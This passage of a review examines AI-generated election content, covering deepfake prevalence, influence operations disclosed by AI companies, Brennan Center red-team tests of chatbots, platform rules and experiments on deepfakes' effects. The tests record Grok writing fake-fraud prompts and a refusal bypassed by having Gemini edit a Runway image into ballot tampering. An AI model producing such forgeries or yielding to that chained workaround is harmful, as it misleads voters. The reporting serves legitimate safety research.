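The image figure is shaky. The researchers tested the model on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI. It disagreed with the labels by missing AI images in 16.5% of all cases and by flagging genuine ones in 5.2%. Since only half of the images were genuine, that second number means about 18 false positives among 170 genuine images, or roughly 10%. If *f* is the share of images a detector flags, *d* the share of AI images it catches and *e* the share of genuine images it wrongly flags, the true share of AI images is

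*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*)

With *f* = 0.061, *d* ≈ 0.67 and *e* ≈ 0.10, the result is negative, which is impossible. Either the model wrongly flags campaign images less often than it did test images, or some of the earlier study's labels were wrong. In both cases, the share of flagged images that AI made is unknown. The image measure therefore may not be a lower bound on actual use, although the researchers describe their measures that way.

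Trends are less sensitive to such errors, as long as the errors stay about the same from year to year. Each campaign received a score from 0 (no detected AI) to 1 (all AI), which averaged its texts and images in proportion to their number. Between 2024 and 2025, the average score rose from 0.057 to 0.076 for state house candidates and from 0.055 to 0.089 for state senate candidates. It more than doubled for US House candidates, to 0.135, but only six special elections took place that year. For mayoral candidates, it rose from 0.029 to 0.060 between 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off. These comparisons involve different places as well as different years, because 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025. Still, the increase in several kinds of race suggests that AI use is growing.

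Hardly any campaign disclosed its use of AI. The researchers found only one website that mentioned AI-generated content, and they found no label or caption disclosing AI on any of 505 X posts with images the model had flagged. False positives weaken the X result, since genuine photographs need no label. The missing labels also don't show that campaigns broke the law, because most state laws require labels only on deceptive material. In spending reports, 129 candidates listed payments for AI tools, but only four had bought one that could produce images or other graphics. Most of the popular purchases were for contacting voters or for office work.

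Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were 0.014 lower on average, a relative difference of about 20%. Republicans scored only 0.003 higher than Democrats, although four-fifths of the paid ads were Republican. Detector errors make differences between groups look smaller, so the true party gap may be wider than 0.003. But the most likely explanation for the contrast is that both parties use AI for routine text and pictures, while Republicans and their outside groups made most of the AI-generated attack videos, which this study did not cover.

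The researchers also examined whether candidates use less AI in states that regulate it in elections. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and allowed for changes over the same period elsewhere. Fourteen states changed their rules at a time that made this possible. The estimates below are on a scale that is almost identical to the 0-to-1 score when scores are small:

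| Candidates | Difference under a state law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal (817 candidates) | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State (6,205) | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal (144) | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal interval excludes zero. The researchers describe the results as no measurable reduction in their abstract and as a modest reduction in federal races in their introduction. They caution that the federal difference is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Their simpler regression, without the before-and-after comparison, gives estimates in the opposite direction, with scores 0.003 higher where a state required disclosure and 0.009 higher where it prohibited deceptive AI content. The estimates show no clear effect overall. Candidates would have little reason to change how they write policy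 pages in response to laws aimed at deceptive fakes.

### AI images in the 2025 Canadian election

Social media also carries material from people outside the campaigns. Livernoche and colleagues examined 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025, the week of Canada's federal election. They call any AI-generated image a deepfake, even if it doesn't show a specific person. Their detector was more reliable than the one in the American study. On 1,220 images from the same platforms, it correctly classified 99.2% of the genuine images and 77.9% of the AI-generated ones. Correcting for these error rates with the formula raises the estimated share of AI images from the 5.9% detected to about 6.6%.

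X had the highest rate of detected deepfake images, at 7.9%, compared with 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. But the detected deepfakes received only 0.5% of the views on X. Accounts with small followings posted most of them.

Benign and non-political deepfakes made up 49.4% of the total, although the researchers write that they were the majority. The rest included defamation, propaganda, conspiracy stories, attacks on identity groups and realistic imitations of news pictures. These imitations were uncommon but received more views than any other political category except the benign one. An average over all AI images therefore understates the reach of these imitations, which are the most likely to deceive.

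Accounts that a language model classed as right-leaning used AI in 9.2% of their images, compared with 3.9% for left-leaning accounts. Part of that gap arose because more than half of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where AI images were rare among all users. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%, while on Bluesky the share was slightly higher for left-leaning accounts.

### The 78 election deepfakes of 2024

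An earlier count used known incidents instead of a sample of posts. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, presented the news through AI avatars to protect themselves from the government. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, with actors, photo editors or voice impressionists, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each time.

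The review is good evidence that not every political use of AI is fraudulent, though its even split describes newsworthy cases and not AI content in general. The cost argument applies to one forgery at a time. A few hundred dollars per forgery is no obstacle to a party, but it discourages someone who wants to make fifty versions, or an angry individual with no budget.

### Sexual deepfakes of women in politics

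In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for the names of members of the US Congress and found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual imagery depicting 26 members, 25 of them women. Those 25 made up about one in six of the women in Congress, and the group calculated that women were some 70 times as likely as men to be targets. Younger members were also more likely to be targeted, but party made no difference. In Britain, Channel 4 News reported in July 2024 that one site held about 400 doctored sexual pictures of more than 30 prominent politicians.

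The 35,000 figure counts mentions rather than separate forgeries, so the number of women affected is more informative. The searches cannot show how many women left politics, or never stood for office, because of such pictures. They also covered only national politicians, who have staff and lawyers to get material removed, and left out local councillors.

### Raza's case that the expected threat did not arrive

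Raza argued in May 2026 that researchers had spent nearly a decade preparing for the wrong danger. Of 389 papers from 2017 to 2025 on detecting a specific kind of deepfake, 71% dealt with videos of public figures. Another 28.5% dealt with synthetic audio, almost always in pre-recorded clips rather than live calls. One paper was mainly about sexual deepfake images of classmates or acquaintances.

The harms from AI-generated media grew outside politics. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024 involved more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Complaints to the FBI about fraud with synthetic media increased more than tenfold over several years. Raza concludes that researchers should turn to live voice-clone calls, intimate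 imagery and material that spreads through messaging apps.

These figures use different units, and each depends partly on how hard someone looked or how readily victims came forward, so they cannot rank the harms precisely. Raza claims only that they establish the direction and rough size of the mismatch, and a gap between one research paper and thousands of victims is wide enough to support that claim.

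The objection Raza takes most seriously is that the political catastrophe may not have happened yet. Raza concedes that a few quiet years prove little and that the 2028 elections may be different, but argues that the dispute is over where additional research effort should go, and that guarding against a possible harm does not justify neglecting one that is already widespread. This argument is persuasive about research budgets but less reassuring for election officials, who have to prepare for rare events as well as common ones.

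Another objection is that the catastrophe did not happen because researchers had prepared for it. Raza replies that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed the known fakes, usually without detection software, and that platforms' transparency reports for 2024 do not document detectors in wide enough use to have had that effect. Raza adds that no one has produced a record of dangerous fakes that detection stopped. The first two points are strong. The third is weaker, because forgers who give up for fear of exposure leave no record, and those refused service by an AI company appear only in the company's files.

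The midterms came after the paper and complicate its thesis. There is now a lot of synthetic video of politicians, but it is mostly paid advertising from parties and their allies rather than anonymous forgeries meant to pass for leaked footage.

### What the counts leave out

The schoolchildren's fakes in South Korea spread mainly through encrypted group chats, which none of these counts cover. The Canadian researchers also excluded reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which kept out spam but may have removed some throwaway accounts used only to spread a forgery.

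The fakes missing from these counts are probably more convincing than the known ones, so scaling up the known cases would not correct the total. In the Canadian test, the detector missed about one fake in five. If those were the most realistic, the study's estimate that harmful deepfakes made up 0.1% of views is too low by more than the miss rate alone would suggest, because realistic images also attracted more viewers.

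The lack of audio is an even larger gap. The Canadian study covered still images, the University of Washington study covered text and images, and the Wesleyan count covered paid advertising, so none of them would have picked up the cloned Biden calls in New Hampshire.

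## Disclosures and audits: influence operations and the safeguards of AI companies and platforms

AI companies can see the instructions that users type into their models, and counts of public posts do not include these. Since 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used these records to describe influence operations whose accounts it has banned. Its reports show in unusual detail how propagandists work, but they are a poor guide to how many operations exist, because a company can investigate only the accounts it notices on its own service.

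### How investigators find an operation

Investigations often begin with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that the company investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI also gives information to platforms. According to its *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts used to write articles for an Iranian operation's websites, some of which Microsoft had already reported. OpenAI then shared its findings, and Meta confirmed that an Instagram account OpenAI had identified also had Iranian connections.

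Governments can also draw on intercepted messages and human informants. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) mentions that US intelligence officials declassified reports in 2024 on foreign operations that were trying out AI. That source has since weakened. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, said the federal government had stopped supporting the system through which election officials, companies and national security staff exchanged warnings.

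These methods produce a selective sample. A propagandist who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company. One who uses several services leaves each company with only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other video models. Tips lead investigators to networks that someone already suspects. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the prompts. If OpenAI reports more operations than it did the year before, the reason may be more propaganda or more investigators.

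Many of the disclosed operations reached few people. OpenAI grades them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity that stays on one platform, to Category Six, for operations that call for violence or provoke a policy response. The scale measures spread, so an operation could score high without persuading anyone. One Russian operation posed as an African news service. OpenAI counted 172 followers on its main X account and about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, and found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them.

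OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares AI-generated posts from a single batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more than the use of AI. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, had likewise said in 2024 that distribution remained the main difficulty for influence operators, KQED reported.

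### The Iranian operation with seven invented journalists

An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 got round this obstacle by reaching readers through real publications. OpenAI called it "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The operators invented seven freelance writers, most of them supposedly American, and gave several of them social media profiles.

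*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes the operators' routine for submitting articles. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the text against a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote a covering email to the editor. It also wrote a professional biography for one of the invented writers, "Michael Harrison". An editor who looked up the name might find earlier articles, the biography and several matching profiles.

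One column, by an invented author called "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher did not check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. PeaceVoice did not know that Hoskins was invented.

OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The pace picked up in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though most of them probably never opened any of the articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian. *Iran-based network used AI and fake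 journalists to place articles* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that the comments portrayed the United States as aggressive, Israel as unreliable and Iran as a victim. They drew few likes, views or replies.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) calls the articles fabricated news stories. Mina is more careful, noting that their arguments were not necessarily false. The operators lied about who was behind the articles, so a fact-checker who tested only the claims might have found nothing wrong.

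OpenAI banned the accounts, whose users wrote mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. It did not identify the people or organisations behind them. Meta had already removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August. Some publications deleted articles or reviewed their procedures, and PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. By the time of the disclosure, the operation had been placing articles for well over a year. The ban probably did little to hinder the operators, since they could use other models to edit English and write to editors.

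OpenAI's report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America, which relied even less on AI. Its operators set up a fake research centre and recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to help with forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

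Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, disclosed in September that someone had given Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know the activist was being impersonated.

### A Russian-linked site before and after it adopted AI

Company reports rarely show how much difference AI made, because investigators usually discover an operation after it has started using AI. DC Weekly, a fake American news site, allows a comparison. In *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected an almost complete record of its articles before the BBC exposed the site as part of a Russian operation. They analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November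 2023.

Until 20 September the site copied stories nearly word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, its articles still followed stories published elsewhere, often by Fox News, but the wording was new. The operators sometimes forgot to delete notes that the model had added, including a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article and descriptions of the slant the model had followed, such as cynicism about NATO or support for Donald Trump.

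After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers compared this output with the busier part of the earlier period, because a drop in the two months before the switch would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out other causes, such as a change in the operation's budget. Copying a story takes less work than having a model rewrite it, so AI-written text does not obviously explain the higher output. AI may instead have saved time in choosing stories, since the leaked notes show that a model scored source articles for importance.

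Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to divide the vocabulary of the articles into 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each article's mixture:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and the value rises as the mix of topics becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the researchers describe it as almost double. Because entropy measures how mixed each article is, a site that covered 28 subjects in 28 single-topic articles would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, because operators who could use a model to add the desired slant to mainstream stories no longer had to copy from sites that already shared it.

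In a survey experiment, the articles from the AI period were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Yet most of the site's articles were camouflage for more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. AI helped the operators keep the site looking like a newspaper, but the comparison cannot show whether it helped the yacht story spread.

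### The forecast of AI swarms

DC Weekly and Bogus Bylines both depended on people to run them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) forecasts operations that would need hardly any people. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

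Such a swarm might begin by mapping who talks to whom and picking out receptive communities. Its agents would join these communities, post like ordinary members and approve of one another's posts. They would try many versions of a message, measure the response and copy the most successful. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and one operator could control a thousand supporters who appear independent.

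The article mixes findings with projections, which the table separates:

| Element | Observed | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies | Agents shift a community's opinions over months or years |
| Coordination | Researchers have built groups of agents that plan and communicate | One operator runs thousands of personas with little oversight |
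| Adaptation | Operators use AI to fit texts to particular outlets | Agents run millions of small tests and spread the winning messages |
| AI training data | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, apparently to feed AI models | Later models absorb the false stories and repeat them |

In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) still reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The paper distinguishes swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally controlled networks of fake personas. Bogus Bylines was not a swarm, because its operators approved ChatGPT's revisions themselves.

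Russia's influence operation during the 2016 US election employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as showing the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But if the operation failed because it reached so few persuadable people, a larger volume of posts would fail too. The forecast that AI will make such operations more effective therefore depends on whether AI agents can win the trust of people outside that small audience, and no one has yet documented a real operation doing so.

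The lack of documented swarms is only moderately reassuring, because a successful one would look like many unconnected people. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously look for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts and let outsiders audit the results. Platforms would not have to judge whether each post is true, but they would wrongly flag some genuine users, since real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

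### The Brennan Center's tests of chatbots

Disclosures describe misuse that a company noticed, whereas a Brennan Center study that ran from February to August 2026 tested what the safeguards would let through. Its text test covered six chatbots: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity's Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). The testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, using the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They asked about rigged voting machines, mass fraud, voting by noncitizens and similar claims, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed.

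No chatbot endorsed any of the conspiracy theories, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, obtained a similar result in September. In its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%.

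Old conspiracy theories are an easy test for AI models, because their training data includes years of rebuttals. Norden expects most new conspiracy theories to repeat old themes, but a false story about a particular candidate may have no rebuttal yet. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

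In the Brennan Center's second test, which was about making forgeries, all the chatbots gave advice on how to make deceptive content convincing. When the testers asked for 100 ready-made prompts for fake evidence of election fraud, most refused, but Grok wrote them, with a note that its rules did not forbid election disinformation. The testers then gave such prompts to image, video and audio tools, and every tool produced at least some convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

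Testers easily got around some refusals. Runway, a video and image generator, made a scene of ballot tampering but showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots.

In October, the Brennan Center gave its image prompts to six generators again. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company. Ahmed describes the main changes:

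| System | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Put a visible mark on its images | Left the mark out |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made one, with some garbled text |
| ChatGPT, election fraud images | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made only cartoon-like pictures |
| ChatGPT, fake Homeland Security memo | Slower version insisted on marking it as fictional; faster version removed the mark | Slower version refused; faster version drew a cartoon |

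"More willing than ever" is a strong title for these results, since ChatGPT improved and a missing mark on Gemini's pictures is not a change in what Gemini will generate. The tests show that an ordinary user can obtain election forgeries from major products, but not how often an attempt succeeds. In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on four image generators for *Fake Image Factories* and obtained election disinformation in 41% of cases. Its prompts and products differ too much from those tested in 2026 for the results to be compared.

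Companies' own figures have the opposite gap. OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the major-party candidates in the month before the 2024 US election (Greene et al., 2025). That total does not show how many requests were jokes or repeat attempts, or how many forbidden images ChatGPT made anyway.

Finally, the testers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made, and some falsely attributed the images to real events or photographers. A California law that took effect on 2 August requires AI companies to put identifying data in the images their tools make, but according to Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026), most chatbots do not look for it. Norden named Gemini as the exception, saying that it read the data, did better than before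 and told users that the data did not settle whether an image was authentic.

### The Munich accord and the platforms' rules

The most prominent promise to prevent such misuse is an accord that 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They agreed to assess their models for risks, try to detect deceptive election content, respond to it on their platforms and tell the public what they were doing. The accord covered realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that impersonate candidates or officials or mislead people about how to vote. It did not cover text, so it would not have applied to a campaign like Bogus Bylines.

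The commitments were voluntary and applied to the 2024 elections. In August 2026 Norden said the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and companies had published no recent progress reports. He thought companies were no longer under pressure to act because the political climate had changed. The accord may have encouraged some of the safeguards that companies built in 2024, but nobody can say how many forgeries it prevented because it had no agreed measure of success or outside auditor.

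In November 2023, Google began requiring advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content in political ads. Meta did the same in January 2024. For ordinary posts, Facebook long relied on professional fact-checkers. When one of them rated a post false, Facebook attached a warning and showed the post to fewer people, as it did with the Šimečka recording in Slovakia. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace this programme in the United States with user-written notes modelled on X's Community Notes.

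On X, volunteers write notes and rate one another's. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so X's software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

*r* = *μ* + *bᵤ* + *bₙ* + *fᵤ·fₙ*

The term *μ* is the average rating, *bᵤ* reflects how generous the user is, and *fᵤ·fₙ* is large when the user and the note share a viewpoint. The software infers these viewpoints from past ratings. The remaining term, *bₙ*, measures the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X shows a note publicly only if this value is high enough.

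This method protects against partisan fact-checking, but volunteers from different camps have to see the post, rate the note and agree, which may take too long in the last days before a vote.

Some evidence suggests that volunteers notice synthetic media. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the number of Community Notes mentioning AI grew by an average of 130% a month between January 2023 and January 2024. Steady growth at that rate would have multiplied the monthly number by about 22,000 in a year, so the average probably reflects a few huge jumps from a very low starting point. The figure also only measures how often notes mentioned AI, and some of those notes may have been wrong or never shown to the public. Researchers could test whether notes slow the spread of forgeries by comparing synthetic posts whose notes barely qualified for display with similar posts whose notes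 barely missed.

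## Experiments: what a deepfake does to beliefs and votes

Since 2019, experiments that randomly assign people to watch a deepfake or something else have usually found that the deepfake makes viewers think somewhat worse of the politician it imitates. The evidence that video deceives people better than a written lie is much weaker. Few of the experiments asked people how they would vote.

### The standard design

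These experiments compare people who watch a deepfake with a control group, and the meaning of the difference depends on what the control group sees. If it sees nothing, the difference is the full effect of the deepfake. If it reads the same false claim as text, the difference is what the video adds. Some experiments instead show the control group a genuine clip of the same politician, which isolates the effect of the altered words. But if the genuine clip is likeable, it may raise the politician's ratings and make the deepfake look more harmful than it is.

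Participants then say whether the event really happened, how they feel about the politician and sometimes how they would vote. A forgery can change one of these answers and leave the others alone. Because studies use different rating scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary:

*d* = (average of comparison group − average of deepfake group) / standard deviation

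A *d* of zero means no difference. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62% of the comparison group rate the politician higher than the average person in the deepfake group does.

### The first experiments in Britain and the Netherlands

The earliest experiment on a political deepfake used a 2018 video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. In the second half of the video, the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he supplied the voice. The researchers divided 2,005 people in Britain into three groups. One saw only the four-second insult, another saw a 26-second clip that ended with it, and the third saw the whole video.

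About one person in six said that Obama really had used the insulting word about Trump, and those who saw the reveal were no less likely to say so. The shortened clips mainly left people unsure, with 35% to 37% of their viewers answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. Everyone watched some version of the video, so the experiment could not show how many Britons would have given the same answers without seeing it.

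It also did not measure what participants thought of the politicians. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, with 278 Dutch participants, about half of them Christians. The researchers made a five-second deepfake in which a leading Christian Democrat appeared to joke about the crucifixion. People who watched the deepfake rated him 4.31 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.62 among those who watched the original clip (*d* ≈ 0.30). Ratings of his party did not differ significantly.

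The forgery was crude. The researchers wrote that the mouth sometimes moved like a ventriloquist dummy's, but only 12 participants said that someone had probably manipulated the video.

Dobber and colleagues also expected the joke to do more damage among Christians. That result would have suggested that forgers could gain by choosing their audience, but Christians as a whole did not react more strongly. The researchers found a larger effect only among very religious people who had voted for the party, and just 14 such people saw the deepfake and ten saw the original. With groups this small, a few unusual people can produce a large difference. Non-religious people who saw the deepfake rated a populist party more than a point higher on an 11-point scale, which also looks like chance because the clip had nothing to do with that party. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a deepfake can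 hurt a politician, but weak evidence that microtargeting increases the harm.

### Video compared with text and audio

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether forged video does more harm than the same lie in print, using a sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. They hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren to act out invented scandals in a kitchen, then used AI to turn the performance into deepfakes.

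Participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed of real news. Depending on their group, the feed also contained the deepfake, a fake audio recording, a written report of the scandal, an openly comic sketch, a real attack ad or nothing extra. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) reports that the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, about the same share as the audio recording and the written report.

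*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes a smaller experiment, with 443 participants, on deepfakes that an amateur could make at home. The fakes showed Irish politicians in invented scandals, and the researchers asked who remembered the events. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* gives the results, which the table sets beside those for Warren:

| Experiment and outcome | Text | Audio | Video |
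|---|---|---|---|
| Warren: thought the scandal was real | 42% | 44% | 42% |
| Irish politicians: falsely remembered the event | 6% | 14% | 14%, or 25% with a paid tool |

The measures differ, since a person can believe a report without claiming to remember the event. The higher figure for the paid tool suggests that quality matters, and free tools have improved greatly since these researchers made their fakes. Even so, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* concludes that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. One of the two stories had no effect on political attitudes. In some cases a deepfake reduced participants' stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but that is the largest effect in a small experiment and probably overstates the typical effect.

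Text and video may still differ in how much they hurt a politician's popularity. Nieman Lab reported figures from an early version of the Warren study, in which participants rated Warren on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who saw the deepfake rated Warren 4.5 points lower than people who saw no extra item, and 2.9 points lower than people who read the text. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so the data fit both no difference and a sizeable one. The study's evidence that video is no more damaging than text is therefore weaker than its evidence that video is no more believable.

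*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged a politician's reputation and changed voting intentions, whereas text alone did not. Videos altered with ordinary editing software did as much harm as AI-generated ones. The politician was fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinion of the person. For an unknown candidate, video of any kind may do more damage than the Warren experiment suggests.

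### Fakes that do damage without being believed

A forgery may hurt its target even when most viewers doubt it. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed each of 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One contained a genuine interview clip about Christianity and peace in Europe. The other three claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these put a false caption on the genuine clip, one used a clip edited with ordinary software, and one used a deepfake.

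Viewers found the deepfake the least credible of the four. Those who saw it nevertheless rated von der Leyen's integrity at 3.54 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.06 among those who saw the genuine clip (*d* = 0.30). They also agreed more strongly with the false claim that she favoured Christian refugees. The ordinary edit increased agreement with this claim at least as much, so the result does not depend on AI. Neither fake significantly changed agreement with three other false statements about refugees and religion in the EU.

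A minority of people could have been completely taken in without the average showing it. If they fully explained the false belief, it should have depended on how credible people found the video. Weikmann and colleagues looked for this link but found none.

A larger experiment had a similar result. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes how Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but rated both politicians lower after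 watching the fakes.

The politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly, since opponents' ratings of them were already about as low as possible. Dobber and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant drop in ratings among people who had voted for the Christian Democrats. The content may explain the difference, because supporters can more easily excuse a tasteless joke than a speech in favour of the other side. The Pelosi deepfake changed Americans' opinions of her but did not make them more sympathetic to the riot.

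One explanation, from philosopher Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, is that people who watch a public figure do something bad may keep the negative emotion even if they know the footage is synthetic (quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). If so, an attack ad can work even when nobody mistakes it for real footage.

The most believable fake is not necessarily the most harmful. In another part of the Warren study, 89% of participants correctly recognised a deepfake in which Donald Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about taxes. Few voters would change sides over that point. In a direct test with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people, viewers found implausible deepfakes less credible, but those fakes did more damage to the politician.

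### How long the damage lasts and whether corrections repair it

Hameleers and colleagues questioned participants again two days after the first survey and once more three days later. By the end of the week, the damage had largely faded. Americans who saw the deepfake twice reacted more negatively, so the damage might last longer in a campaign if rivals and news programmes keep repeating a clip.

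Because a forgery's effect fades, forgers have another reason to wait until just before a vote, although an earlier forgery may still be fresh in the minds of people who vote early or by post.

Corrections had different effects in the experiments. Hameleers and colleagues showed some participants a point-by-point fact-check directly after the video, and this further reduced belief in it but did not restore the politician's ratings. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it completely. Dan's participants knew nothing about the fictitious politician except what the researchers showed them, so the correction took away their only reason for disliking the politician. This may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

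Ethics rules make lasting effects hard to study, because researchers have to tell participants the truth when an experiment ends. The follow-up to the Irish experiment found no lasting change in 300 people's beliefs or memories, but the researchers had already told them which stories were false. This result is evidence that a full explanation works, but it doesn't show that false memories disappear without one. Voters who see a forgery outside an experiment may never receive such an explanation.

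### The Utah Valley University study of June 2026

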